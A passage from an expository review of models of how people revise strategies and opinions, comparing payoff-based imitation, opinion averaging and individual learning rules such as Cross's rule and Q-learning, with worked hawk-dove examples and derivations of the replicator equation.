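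In a well-mixed population, this optimum wouldn't exist. The gap between the mean payoffs of A and B there is (b + c)(2x − 1), so raising the cost has the same effect as raising the benefit. On a network, the cost changes who gets copied. At c = 0.1, a hub with 50 contacts, half of whom agree with it, earns 22.5, while a person with six contacts, half of whom agree, earns 2.7. Other people copy the hub, and a stable camp forms around it that is slow to merge with others. At c = 5, the hub earns −100 and the other person −12, so few people copy the hub and large camps have trouble forming. An intermediate cost avoids both problems. The result therefore depends heavily on adding up payoffs over contacts, which gives people with many contacts very high or very low payoffs.

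An opinion can also have its own appeal. In *Game-theoretical approach for opinion dynamics on social networks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave each opinion a basic score from public information, such as reviews of a holiday destination, and added positive or negative feedback from contacts. They asked when a single person holding opinion A is more likely to convert everyone than in the voter model, assuming that scores only weakly influence copying.

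If only public information counts, A needs the higher basic score on every network. If only the reward for agreement counts, A's reward must exceed B's by a factor that depends on the network. In a large well-mixed population, A's reward must be more than twice B's. A new opinion is at a disadvantage here because its first holder has nobody to agree with, so it must do much better later to make up for its poor start.

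### When people copy stubbornness

In Galam and Jacobs's model the share of inflexible people is fixed, whereas Soares and Fontanari treat inflexibility as part of what people copy. In their model, a floater, meaning someone who can still change their mind, may become inflexible by copying an inflexible person. Inflexible people always earn the high payoff, even when the whole group disagrees with them.

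In one example with groups of four, 35% of the population are floaters who hold A, 55% are floaters who hold B, and 10% are inflexible A holders. Their mean payoffs are 0.63, 0.74 and 1, and the population average is 0.73. At first, inflexible people gain 2.7 percentage points per unit of time and B floaters gain 0.7, while A floaters lose 3.5. The inflexible therefore grow at the expense of people who already agree with them. Once A has a majority, B declines and disappears. In the end everyone holds A, with about three inflexible people for every floater.

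If there are inflexible people on both sides, neither opinion can disappear. Floaters then always risk being in a minority, so they earn less on average than inflexible people, and their share shrinks until none are left. Inflexible A and B holders earn the same, so the ratio between them never changes. If 2% of the population start as inflexible A holders and 1% as inflexible B holders, the population ends up two-thirds A and one-third B. The voter model gives the same split, but there 97% of the population can still change their minds.

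This can take a long time. If nearly all the floaters in that example already hold A, they are almost never outvoted in groups of four, and inflexible people make up half the population only after about 3,500 units of time. We can learn little from such a distant outcome about a public debate that lasts a few months.

The more important question is whether people copy stubbornness at all. A person can adopt a friend's view on a tax without adopting the friend's refusal to reconsider it. If people copy only the view, the share of inflexible people stays fixed and the extremist outcome cannot arise. The constant high payoff both rewards inflexible people and ensures that they never switch. A trait that people can copy but never lose will tend to accumulate even without a high payoff.

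In *Breaking co-existence*, Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) combined payoff-based copying with a fixed number of inflexible people. Two people each earn α if they agree and 1 − α if they disagree, and people copy at a rate proportional to the payoff of the opinion they would adopt. When α is below one half, disagreeing earns more than agreeing, and the population normally settles at an even split. Enough inflexible people on one side can still bring everyone to their opinion. At α = 0.4, just over a third of the population must be inflexible for this to happen.

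Inflexible people can fail to eliminate the other opinion if people give small groups more attention than their numbers warrant. Kitching and colleagues study this with the nonlinear voter model, in which the chance of switching is proportional to the other opinion's share raised to a power q. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model of complex contagion has the same equation when payoffs have no effect. When q is below 1, small groups have disproportionate influence, and no number of people inflexible about A can eliminate B while anyone remains free to change. For example, with q = ½ and 20% of the population inflexible about A, about a third of the population still holds B in the long run. Kitching and colleagues note that experiments with people have found this kind of disproportionate influence.

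Whether stubborn voters still benefit when their side is losing also matters. *Dynamics of voting strategies and public good funding* (Engle and Morsky, 2026) models voters who copy one of four strategies. Zealots of each party always vote for it, consensus-makers want a clear majority for either party, and gridlockers want an even split. Here a zealot's payoff depends on the result. If Party 1 wins 90% of the vote, its zealots get 0.98 and those of Party 2 get 0.02. At an even split, all zealots get 0.5 and gridlockers get 1.

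Engle and Morsky find that a local population ends up either in gridlock or with a mix of consensus-makers and zealots. In their simulation of 100 connected towns with random starting shares, about 75% of voters became gridlockers. Zealots lose their advantage because those on the losing side have a reason to give up.

In their equations, zealots of opposing parties never copy each other directly, so they can switch parties only by first becoming consensus-makers or gridlockers. If all voters are zealots, 75% for one party and 25% for the other, their average payoff is 0.68, while a few consensus-makers or gridlockers would get only 0.5 and die out. The losing 25% then have nobody they are willing to copy, though they would switch sides if they could copy the winners.

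*Kinetic modeling for evolutionary opinion games with replicator-driven strategies* (Albi, Piu and Reynolds, 2026) also uses a replicator rule, but has stubbornness compete with willingness to compromise. With fixed payoffs, stubbornness is certain to win only if it has the higher payoff against both stubborn and compromising people. If it has the higher payoff only against compromising people, both attitudes survive. If it has the higher payoff only against stubborn people, the starting shares decide which attitude wins. Compromise wins if it has the higher payoff against both. Soares and Fontanari assume that inflexible people always earn the top payoff, which rules out any case in which compromise does better.

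## Opinions on a scale, and opinions that change together with strategies

Some opinions, such as how high a tax should be, lie on a scale. After talking to someone who prefers a different level, a person may settle somewhere in between, which a yes-or-no model can't describe. People can therefore influence each other without adopting each other's opinions.

### Averaging models

DeGroot's model is one of the earliest of this kind. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of all the opinions, including their own:

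y_i(t+1) = sum over j of w_ij y_j(t).

Here y_i(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and w_ij is the weight that i gives to j. Each person's weights add up to one. Suppose three people favour tax rates of 10%, 20% and 60%, and each gives half the weight to their own opinion and a quarter to each of the others. After one round they favour 25%, 27.5% and 37.5%. Every round cuts each person's distance from the average of 30% to a quarter of what it was, so they soon agree almost exactly.

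The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a fixed conviction u_i that keeps pulling each person back:

y_i(t+1) = θ_i × (sum over j of w_ij y_j(t)) + (1 − θ_i) u_i,

where θ_i is the person's openness to others, from 0 to 1. If the three people start from their convictions and each has an openness of 0.8, they end up at 25%, 27.5% and 37.5% and stay there. Disagreement can therefore last even though everyone keeps listening.

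In bounded-confidence models, people listen only to those whose opinions are already fairly close. In Deffuant's version, two people meet and each moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other:

y_i(t+1) = y_i(t) + μ (y_j(t) − y_i(t)), if the two opinions differ by less than ε.

Otherwise nothing changes. If μ is one half and ε is 15 percentage points, the people at 10% and 20% meet at 15%, and the person at 60% never moves. Populations in this model usually split into a few separate camps.

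None of this is replication. After one round of DeGroot's averaging, nobody holds any of the three original opinions. The person who started at 60% pulled both of the others upwards, but nobody is still at 60%. Averaging also reduces variation much faster than copying whole opinions does, as the calculation about tips showed.

Copying and averaging can still give the same result on average. Suppose each person picks one of the three at random, with the weights as probabilities, and copies that person's whole opinion. The person who started at 10% then stays there half the time, moves to 20% a quarter of the time, and moves to 60% a quarter of the time. The expected result is 25%, as in DeGroot's model. With opinions coded as 0 and 1, this copying process is a version of the voter model. To distinguish copying from averaging, a survey has to report individual answers and not only their average,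 because copying never produces an answer that nobody gave before.

### Imitation, avoidance and compromise

Helbing gives a broader classification in *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions*, covering every possible outcome when two people meet. In imitation, one person adopts the other's behaviour. In avoidance, two people behave alike and one changes in response, as when somebody drops a fashion that has become common. In compromise, two people behave differently and one of them switches to a third behaviour. Helbing set aside the remaining possibility, in which one person adopts the other's behaviour but the other changes too, as very improbable.

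For a single population, and leaving out spontaneous changes, the rate at which users of behaviour i switch to behaviour j is

ρ_ij = R_ij × [ν_im x_j + ν_av x_i + ν_co (1 − x_i − x_j)].

R_ij is the readiness to make that switch, and the three ν's are the rates of imitation, avoidance and compromise. Imitation requires meeting someone who uses j, avoidance requires meeting someone who uses i, and compromise requires meeting someone who uses neither. If nobody uses j, the imitation term is zero, but the other two can still introduce j.

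Avoidance can also stop a popular behaviour from taking over. Suppose everyone prefers one of two coat styles by one unit of utility. In one of Helbing's versions, the readiness to switch is e raised to the gain in utility, so it is 2.72 towards the preferred coat and 0.37 away from it. Everyone ends up in the preferred coat with imitation alone, but its share settles at 73% with avoidance alone.

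Helbing also simulated two groups choosing among three behaviours. When the groups had different favourites and people only imitated, the behaviour that neither group favoured disappeared. When people also compromised, some of them settled on that third behaviour.

The replicator equation follows from this scheme only if the rates of avoidance and compromise are zero and readiness follows proportional imitation. The equation covers imitation and, with an extra term, spontaneous change. The averaging models count as compromise because the new behaviour lies between the two old ones.

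### Moving part of the way towards success

Some models combine the direction of success-based copying with the small steps of averaging. Griffin, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2019), in *Consensus and Information Cascades in Game-Theoretic Imitation Dynamics*, placed players on a network and gave each a mixed strategy, such as playing hawk with probability 0.2. Each player plays every neighbour, adds up the payoffs, and then shifts towards the neighbours who earned more:

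y_i(t+1) = y_i(t) + α × (sum over j of κ_ij (y_j(t) − y_i(t))).

Here y_i is player i's probability of playing hawk, α is a step size between 0 and 1, and κ_ij is j's share of the total payoff gap between i and all of i's better-earning neighbours. Suppose a player at 0.2 has one neighbour at 0.6 who earned 3 more and another at 0.4 who earned 1 more. The weights κ_ij are three quarters and one quarter, so the target, the neighbours' weighted average, is 0.55. With α = 0.1, the player moves to 0.235, a strategy that nobody had used before.

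The paper calls this proportional imitation, but the payoff gaps only determine how much weight a player gives each better-earning neighbour, not the size of the step. A player with a single better-earning neighbour moves a fraction α of the way towards that neighbour whether the gap is 100 points or 0.01, and doesn't move if the gap is zero.

The rule is DeGroot's average with weights that change as payoffs change, so agreement depends on who keeps earning more than whom. Griffin and colleagues draw an arrow from each player to every neighbour who earns more. They prove that everyone converges to one strategy if the arrows eventually stop changing, connect the whole network and leave exactly one player with no better-earning neighbour. That player's strategy then stays fixed, and the other players' strategies approach it.

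To apply this theorem, one has to know the future arrows, but one can check another condition for consensus at the start. Players only move towards each other's strategies, so they never leave the range that their strategies initially span. If the top player's lowest possible payoff within that range is above anyone else's highest, that player will always have the highest payoff. If there is also a path of arrows from everyone else to that player, consensus is certain.

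The consensus can be a bad one. Adding 3 points to every payoff in the hawk-dove game would make no difference to the replicator equation, but it can matter here. With the added points, a hawk earns 1 against a hawk and 5 against a dove, while a dove earns 3 against a hawk and 4 against a dove. A hawk at the centre of a network, with ten neighbours who have no other links, earns at least 10 from its ten games, while a neighbour can't earn more than 5 from its one game. Playing more games gives the hawk the higher total, so everyone drifts towards playing hawk and earning 1 per game, although a population of doves would earn 4.

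Griffin and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove in general, that the strategies always settle if the step size is small enough. They also let players occasionally change the network. Either player can cut a link, but both must agree to add one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the network then splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other, and each group agrees on one strategy.

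### Opinions about how to play

In the models so far, people influence either each other's opinions or each other's strategies. *Influence of opinion dynamics on the evolution of games* (Gargiulo and Ramasco, 2012) combines the two. Each player has an opinion φ between −1 and 1 about which strategy is best, and cooperates with probability (1 + φ)/2. A player with φ = −0.4 therefore cooperates 30% of the time.

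Five players at a time share one unit of wealth. If all cooperate, each gets 0.2. Otherwise every defector first takes a portion p and the cooperators split the rest, but if the defectors ask for more than there is, nobody gets anything. With p = 0.4, a single defector gets 0.4 and each cooperator 0.15, while three defectors leave everyone with nothing. With p = 0.1, a single defector gets 0.1 and each cooperator 0.225. A single defector gets more than each cooperator when p is above 0.2, and less when p is below 0.2.

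After playing, a player looks at one other person. If that person earned at least as much and the two opinions differ by less than ε, the player moves halfway towards the other opinion. The other person doesn't move, so payoffs can shift the average opinion. In Deffuant's model the average stays constant because both people move equally.

In simulations with 5,000 players and ε = 0.5, most people came to favour the strategy with the higher payoff, but a small group kept the opposite opinion. That group would die out under the replicator equation, but it survived in the simulations because its members played against everyone and listened only to people with similar opinions, so they never learned from players with higher payoffs. When Gargiulo and Ramasco raised ε, the group dissolved. When ε was very small, hardly anyone changed their mind.

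Payoffs are also a noisy guide in this model, because payoffs come from actions while imitation spreads opinions. A player who usually defects may happen to cooperate, do well, and so pull another player towards defection. Opinions remained widely spread even when players compared accumulated wealth instead of the latest payoff, which might be expected to average out the noise. The distribution of opinions peaked near −0.3, which corresponds to cooperating 35% of the time.

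The share of cooperators hardly depended on the shape of the network. Gargiulo and Ramasco point out that experiments with people had found the same. This only weakly supports the model, because the experimenters had instead explained their result by players' reliance on their own earlier experience. Making 5% of the players unconditional cooperators or defectors also barely changed cooperation, although it visibly altered the distribution of opinions.

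Like this model, *Interplay between social influence and competitive strategical games in multiplex networks* couples a game with social influence, but it also lets strategies spread from person to person. Each player picks a random neighbour and copies that neighbour's strategy with a probability given by the Fermi rule.

### When willingness to compromise adapts

Albi and colleagues start from the Friedkin–Johnsen idea and let openness itself change. Each person has a public opinion v, a private conviction u that never changes, and a propensity to compromise θ, which is the weight on compromise as opposed to stubbornness. When the person meets a partner with opinion v* and propensity θ*, the opinion changes to

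v′ = v + α [θ (v* − v) + (1 − θ)(u − v)] + noise.

If a person with an opinion of 0.2, a conviction of −0.4 and a propensity of 0.7 meets a partner with an opinion of 0.8, the person feels a pull of 0.42 towards the partner's opinion and a pull of 0.18 back towards their own conviction. With α = 0.5 and no noise, the person's opinion moves to 0.32.

The propensity changes as well:

θ′ = θ + β θ(1 − θ) G(θ*),

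where β is a step size and G(θ*) is the payoff of compromise minus the payoff of stubbornness against this partner. With constant payoffs, meaning payoffs that don't depend on anyone's opinion or conviction, the contest between stubbornness and compromise has the four outcomes from the previous section. These regimes also differ in where the average opinion ends up, provided that nobody starts out entirely stubborn or entirely compromising.

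| Compromise pays more against | Long-run propensity to compromise | Long-run average opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| everyone | 1 for everybody | depends on the starting opinions |
| nobody | 0 for everybody | the average conviction |
| stubborn people only | a stable average between 0 and 1 | the average conviction, shifted if propensity and conviction are correlated |
| compromising people only | 1 or 0 for everybody, depending on the starting average | as in the first or second row |

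In the first regime, people eventually ignore their convictions, so their starting opinions can have a permanent effect. This effect is smaller when stubbornness takes longer to fade. If propensity and conviction are unrelated, a fraction e^(−S) of the initial gap between average opinion and average conviction remains, where S is the average stubbornness added up over time. With S = 0.5, 61% of the gap never closes.

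In the third regime, differences between people persist. An example is the hawk-dove game, with stubbornness as hawk and compromise as dove. With the original payoffs, G(θ*) is 2 − 3θ*, so the average propensity to compromise settles at 2/3. In the limit of many people and small steps, everyone's odds of compromising, θ/(1 − θ), grow by the same factor. Suppose half the population starts at 1/6 and the other half at 1/2, so their odds are 1 to 5 and 1 to 1. When the odds have grown fivefold, the two halves are at 1/2 and 5/6. The average is then 2/3, so the change stops with the two halves still apart.

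These differences affect what people say in public. If the more stubborn half has a conviction of 0.6 and the other half a conviction of −0.6, the average conviction is zero, but the average public opinion settles at 0.3 because the stubborn half gives way less. Even if propensity and conviction are unrelated, a model that gives everyone the average propensity predicts the right average opinion but too little disagreement. With propensities of 1/2 and 5/6 and negligible noise, the true variance of opinions is 25% higher than such a model predicts.

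The update of θ has the same form as the replicator equation, and the paper describes it as a counterpart, but it isn't copying. With the same hawk-dove payoffs and β = 0.1, a person at θ = 0.5 who meets a partner at 0.9 moves down to 0.4825, because stubbornness earns a higher payoff against such an accommodating partner. The partner has met somebody fairly stubborn and moves up to 0.9045, so the two end up further apart. A person who meets only completely stubborn people becomes more compromising, even though there is nobody compromising to copy.

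The partner matters only as an opponent, and nobody needs to know what the partner earned. The replicator-type rule changes the weight of each attitude within one person's own mix. This is closer to reinforcement within a person, or to working out a good reply, because each person compares what both attitudes would earn against the partner. Other people do influence a person's opinion, but through averaging rather than copying. The model therefore contains social influence and a replicator-type rule even though nobody in it copies anybody, so finding the replicator equation in a model is not evidence that the people in it imitate.

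### Copying the rules for copying

The copying models so far fix the rule by which people copy, except for Björnerstedt and Schlag's, in which rules compete and spread according to their payoffs. Chavalarias (2005), in *Metamimetic Games Modeling Metadynamics in Social Cognition*, removed this external criterion. In a metamimetic game, a person's copying rule is also a trait that others can copy, and people use their current rule to decide whether to replace it.

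A payoff-maximiser, for example, copies whoever earns most. If the top earner is a conformist, who copies whatever is most common, the maximiser has a reason to become a conformist too. A maximiser who can keep two levels of rules in mind may treat conformity as a means and drop it when it no longer raises their payoff, but one who can keep only one rule in mind has to give up maximising and conform for its own sake.

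The smallest example has two players, who cooperate or defect and are either maximisers or conformists. If only one defects, the defector earns more. Suppose A is a cooperating maximiser and B a defecting conformist. In the first round, A sees that B earned more, so A becomes a conformist and therefore defects as B did. At the same time, B conforms to A by becoming a maximiser, and keeps defecting because defection earned more. In the second round they earn the same, so B has no reason to change, but A conforms to B and becomes a maximiser again. Both are now defecting maximisers and stay that way.

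Six of the sixteen possible states can persist. In four of them the players are identical, and in the other two they are conformists who keep swapping behaviours. If the players occasionally make mistakes, they spend nearly all their time as defecting maximisers.

With more than two people, different standards can coexist. Suppose 60% of a population are cooperating conformists and 40% are defecting maximisers. The conformists are in the majority and the maximisers earn the most, so each group meets its own standard and nobody changes. If defectors earn 2 more than cooperators, the cooperators' share would instead fall at a rate of 0.48 per unit of time under the replicator equation.

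Chavalarias shows that the discrete-time replicator equation is a special case in which everyone has the same fixed rule and copies others with a probability proportional to their payoffs. When people have different rules, no single measure of success drives the whole population, because a conformist's chance of switching to a strategy depends on how many people use each one, while a maximiser's depends on payoffs.

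If a strategy means a behaviour together with a rule, the replicator equation fails even when payoff is redefined as whatever makes a strategy spread. In the two-player example, nobody is a defecting maximiser at the start. B becomes one in the first round by continuing to defect and copying A's rule. The share of defecting maximisers therefore rises from zero, which the replicator equation does not allow.

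The example makes the strong assumption that people can see each other's rules. Two people who both defect look the same even if one does it for the money and the other to fit in. Chavalarias allows for misreading only as random error. The model also has people adopt a rule completely, though Chavalarias notes that they could instead put weights on several rules and shift those weights towards another person's. The copying rules themselves would then spread by averaging.

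## Revision by learning: what it assumes instead

Every copying rule requires someone to copy, so a strategy with no users gains none. People who revise by learning instead work out a good reply or keep track of their own payoffs. They don't need anyone to copy, but most learning rules require something else, such as knowledge of the game or a long memory.

### Working out a reply

Under best response, a person who gets a chance to revise switches to the strategy with the highest mean payoff in the current population state. They have to know the payoff table and the share of the population using each strategy, and work out what each strategy would earn. They don't have to remember anything or see what anyone else earned. A commuter with a live traffic map comes close to this.

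Suppose there are no hawks in the hawk-dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 6. Copiers would stay doves forever, but someone who best-responds calculates that a lone hawk would earn 2 instead of 1, and becomes a hawk. If each person revises once per unit of time on average and x is the share of hawks, then

- dx/dt = 1 − x when x is below 1/3,
- dx/dt = −x when x is above 1/3.

The hawk share reaches 1/3 after about 0.41 units of time and stays there, because dove would be the better reply if there were any more hawks. The share settles this way only if people revise at different times. If everyone revised at once, they would all switch to hawk, earn −2 each, and then switch back to dove.

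Logit choice is the noisy form of best response. A person chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to e^(s × its mean payoff), where s is their sensitivity to payoffs. As Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014) explain in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, the same formula describes someone who maximises expected payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on few strategies. In the hawk-dove game, a person who revises chooses hawk with probability

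1 / (1 + e^(−s(1 − 3x))).

With s = 1 and no hawks present, 73% of those who revise choose hawk. The share of hawks then settles near 0.43, compared with 1/3 under the replicator equation. At 1/3 both strategies earn the same, so half of those who revise choose hawk and the share keeps rising. It stops when hawks earn enough less than doves (0.28 against 0.57) that only about 43% of those who revise choose hawk. With s = 10 the share settles at about 0.35.

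The Fermi rule uses the same S-shaped curve, but under it a person has to meet a hawk before becoming one, so the population comes to rest at 1/3 when people compare mean payoffs.

Noise can also determine which of two equilibria players end up in. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a stag hunt in which two players earn 4 each if they hunt a stag together, a lone stag hunter earns 1, and a hare hunter always earns 3. The players take turns revising by logit choice. With a sensitivity of 2, they both hunt hare 85% of the time and both hunt stag 12%. With a sensitivity of 10, they almost always both hunt hare. Both would earn more from the stag, but hare is safer for a player who can't be sure what the other will do.

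### Keeping a tally of what others do

Few people know the current population state. In fictitious play, a person instead tallies what past opponents did, treats those frequencies as a forecast, and chooses the best reply to it. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) points out that best response in continuous time is a version of this older rule. The person must still know the payoff table but sees only opponents' choices, not their payoffs.

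Someone who has met 6 hawks in 20 encounters expects to earn 0.8 as a hawk and 0.7 as a dove, and so plays hawk. If the next two opponents are also hawks, the tally is 8 out of 22, and dove becomes the better reply.

Old observations count as much as new ones, which makes experienced players slow to adapt. A person who has met 300 doves in a row and then meets only hawks will keep playing hawk, and getting hurt, for about 150 encounters. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, find the same weakness in learning methods that rely on averages over time. If the game changes after T steps, the leftover error takes another nT steps to shrink to 1/(n + 1) of its size.

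According to Garrido-Merchán, players' forecasts converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and in potential games such as hawk-dove. In other games, the forecasts may cycle forever.

Correct forecasts don't guarantee good play, though. Suppose two people play hawk-dove only with each other, and each starts with a tally of one dove for the other. If they choose dove whenever the two moves look equally good, both play hawk once, then dove twice, and repeat. Each correctly concludes that the other plays hawk a third of the time. But they always play hawk in the same rounds, so they average 0 per round instead of the 2/3 they would earn if each independently played hawk with probability 1/3.

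### Learning from one's own payoffs

The remaining rules work without a payoff table. The psychologically inspired rule that Cross published in 1973 is one of the simplest. A person has a probability p_i of choosing each action i. After playing action i and earning r, on a scale from 0 to 1, the person

- raises p_i by α × r × (1 − p_i),
- lowers every other p_j by α × r × p_j.

The step size α is between 0 and 1. The person observes one payoff and remembers nothing except the current probabilities.

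Hawk-dove payoffs run from −2 to 2, so adding 2 and dividing by 4 puts them on the required scale of 0 to 1. Suppose a person plays hawk with probability 0.2 and has a step size of 0.1. Playing hawk against a dove gives r = 1, and the probability of playing hawk rises to 0.28. Playing dove against another dove gives r = 0.75, and the probability of playing hawk falls to 0.185. A fight with another hawk gives r = 0 and changes nothing. Under this rule, even a poor payoff makes the person a little more likely to repeat the action, unless it is the lowest possible payoff, which has no effect.

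Q-learning, a standard method in machine learning, stores an estimate of what each action is worth. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe the version in which a player usually picks the action with the highest value but occasionally picks one at random. After each round, the player updates the value of the action just taken:

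new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (payoff + γ × best value available next).

Here γ measures how much the player cares about the future. The player can also keep separate values for different situations, such as whether the opponent cooperated last time. If γ is zero and there is only one situation, an action's value is a running average of its payoffs, with more weight on recent ones. Suppose a player values hawk at 0.5 and dove at 0.8, with α = 0.1. Three random tries at hawk, each against a dove, raise its value to 0.65, 0.785 and 0.907, and hawk becomes the usual choice.

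Aspiration-based switching requires even less information. People compare their own payoff with a level they hope for, so they don't need to know others' payoffs or what they would have got from the alternative. In the strict version, they repeat their strategy if their payoff exceeds this aspiration and switch if it falls short. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) analyses the probabilistic version, in which people are more likely to switch the further their payoff falls short.

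Whether hawks appear in a population of doves then depends on the aspiration. If everyone follows the strict rule and aspires to 0.5, all the doves earn 1 and are content, so hawks never appear. If a few hawks are already there, everyone who meets one is disappointed and switches, and the share of hawks settles at one half. With an aspiration of 1.5, doves are never satisfied. Hawks appear immediately and settle at 62% of the population, where the average payoff is −0.15, lower than when people aspire to 0.5.

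Zhou and colleagues derive a simple result for people who respond only weakly to payoffs. Strategy A becomes more common than B if

a + b > c + d,

where A earns a against A and b against B, while B earns c against A and d against B. When people switch almost at random, anyone they meet is equally likely to be using either strategy, so what matters is how each strategy does against an even mix. In hawk-dove the two sums are 0 for hawk and 1 for dove, so doves are slightly more common. In the stag hunt they are 5 for stag and 6 for hare, so hare wins here too.

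The condition holds on any network, with any mix of aspirations, as long as people's aspirations don't depend on their current strategy. If people aspire to more when they defect, cooperation can prevail even in the prisoner's dilemma.

### What each rule demands

| Rule | Must people see others' payoffs? | Must they know the game? | What do they remember? | Can they try a strategy nobody uses? | Must others be in the same position? |
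| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional imitation | yes | no | own latest payoff | no | yes |
| Best response | no | yes, and the current shares | nothing | yes, if it is the best reply | no |
| Logit choice | no | yes, and the current shares | nothing | yes | no |
| Fictitious play | no | yes | tally of opponents' choices | yes, if it is the best reply | no |
| Cross's rule | no | no | own choice probabilities | only if their own probability of using it is above zero | no |
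| Q-learning | no | no | a value for each action | yes, through exploration | no |
| Aspiration-based switching | no | no | own aspiration | yes, if dissatisfied | no |

The last column matters whenever people's circumstances differ, as they did for the farmers on wet and dry land. Farmers who learn from their own harvests can't be misled by a neighbour whose land is different. Zheng and colleagues also question whether copiers usually have the information they need, since people often see what others do but not what they earn.

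Copiers can use the results of other people's experiments, an advantage the table leaves out. Someone learning from their own payoffs has to run every experiment themselves, and with 50 possible crops that could take a lifetime. Zhou and colleagues therefore expect people to imitate when they are unsure about the consequences of a choice, and to rely on self-evaluation when information about others is missing, unreliable or hard to get.

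### From reinforcement to the replicator equation

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that when its steps are small, Cross's rule leads to the same equation as the biological model of births and deaths, even though the two look very different.

Let r_i be the mean payoff of action i against the opponents a person currently meets. In one encounter, the person plays i with probability p_i, and this raises p_i by α r_i(1 − p_i) on average. With probability p_j the person plays some other action j, which lowers p_i by α r_j p_i on average. The expected change in p_i is therefore

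α p_i r_i (1 − p_i) − α p_i × (sum over the other actions j of p_j r_j).

Moving the term α p_i² r_i into the sum gives

α p_i × (r_i − sum over all j of p_j r_j).

The sum is now the person's own average payoff, which no one has to calculate. It appears because the probabilities must add up to one, so reinforcing any other action lowers the probability of action i.

Now make α very small and count 1/α encounters as one unit of time. The probabilities barely move over a short period, but the person has many encounters in it, so good and bad luck average out. In the limit,

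dp_i/dt = p_i × (mean payoff of i − the person's average payoff).

This is the replicator equation with one person's choice probabilities in place of population shares. If a person plays hawk with probability 0.2 against opponents who do the same, the expected change in that probability is 0.0016 per encounter with α = 0.1, or 0.016 per unit of time. This is a quarter of the original rate, because the payoffs were divided by 4, and the same speed as Schlag's version of proportional imitation.

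The theorem covers any fixed stretch of time, but not the infinite future with a fixed step size. Ianni (2011) notes that players who follow Cross's rule may fail to learn an equilibrium action even though every alternative has a lower payoff. Suppose action A always gives a payoff of 0.8 and action B always gives 0.4. A person with a step size of 0.5 who starts equally likely to play either action has about a 5% chance of playing B in every round forever, since each use of B makes the next more likely. With very small steps, this chance is almost zero.

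The result also depends on how people treat failures. In a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin give conditions for the replicator limit and find that a second effect, called probability matching, also appears when those conditions don't hold. Suppose A succeeds 70% of the time and B succeeds the other 30%. If a failure lowers an action's probability just as strongly as a success raises it, the expected change in the probability p of playing A is α(0.7 − p). The person ends up choosing A about 70% of the time and succeeding 58% of the time, although always choosing A would succeed 70% of the time.

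### Two learners, or many

When two learners face each other, a separate equation describes each one's behaviour, and the other's behaviour determines the payoffs in it. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) simulated pairs of Cross learners with a step size of 0.001 in three games, and the learners' paths followed these paired equations precisely.

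In hawk-dove, a pair behaves quite differently from a population. If one player uses hawk with probability x and the other with probability y, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 3y)/4

and likewise for y. Suppose they start at 0.4 and 0.3. The first player faces a fairly peaceful opponent and becomes more aggressive, while the second faces an aggressive one and backs down. Eventually one always plays hawk and the other always plays dove. The outcome in which both play hawk a third of the time is now unstable.

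Exploration can restore actions that a player has almost stopped using. In a common form of Q-learning, players choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/τ), where a higher "temperature" τ means more exploration. Bloembergen and colleagues report that these probabilities then follow an equation with two terms, a replicator term divided by τ and a term that pushes the probabilities towards an even mix. Ordinary Q-learning follows this equation only roughly, because it updates only the value of the action just taken, so the values of rarely used actions become outdated. A variant that makes larger updates for rarer actions follows it closely.

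At a temperature of 1, both hawk-dove players settle at a hawk probability of 0.43, the same as for logit choice. At 0.5, one settles at 0.85 and the other at 0.04. The players' probabilities diverge below a temperature of about 0.73. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) credits Leonardos and Piliouras with showing that exploration can change the stability of equilibria in this way.

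In a large population with random encounters, Cross learners with identical probabilities follow the ordinary one-population equation. If their probabilities differ, the share of hawk play changes more slowly. In the extreme case, where 20% of people always play hawk and 80% always play dove, the share doesn't change. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that a Cross learner never revises again once a probability reaches 0 or 1. Copiers in the same population would start switching immediately.

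### Perfect and fading memory

Exponential weights is another learning rule that leads to the replicator equation. A person keeps a running total of each action's payoffs and chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(total). The odds of choosing A over B are e^(total of A − total of B), so the log of these odds grows at a rate equal to the difference in mean payoffs. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that differentiating the choice probabilities gives exactly the replicator equation.

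The person needs a score even for actions they didn't take. Someone who knows the game and sees the opponent's choice can calculate it. Otherwise, they can divide each payoff they receive by the probability with which they chose that action. A person who plays hawk a fifth of the time and earns 2 would add 10 to hawk's score, which makes up for adding nothing the four-fifths of the time when they don't play it.

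Exponential weights uses the same formula as logit choice, but its rest point in hawk-dove is 1/3, while that of logit choice is 0.43. Exponential weights applies the formula to total payoffs, so even a tiny difference keeps accumulating, and the probabilities stop moving only when payoffs are equal. Logit choice responds only to the current difference, so it can come to rest while payoffs are still unequal.

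Forgetting connects the replicator equations to logit choice. If old payoffs fade at a rate λ, the total for each action grows by its mean payoff and shrinks by λ times itself. Once the totals stop changing, the difference between them is the difference in mean payoffs divided by λ, and the person's behavior follows logit choice with a sensitivity of 1/λ. With λ = 1, the hawk share is again 0.43. In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield likewise obtain the ordinary replicator equations from reinforcement learning only when the learners have perfect memory.

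### One equation, several explanations

The same curve can therefore describe hawks having more offspring, doves copying successful hawks, or people gradually learning from their own fights. A researcher who records only the hawk share over time, and finds that it follows the replicator equation, can't tell which of the three produced it. The speed of the change doesn't help much to distinguish them, because each mechanism has an adjustable rate.

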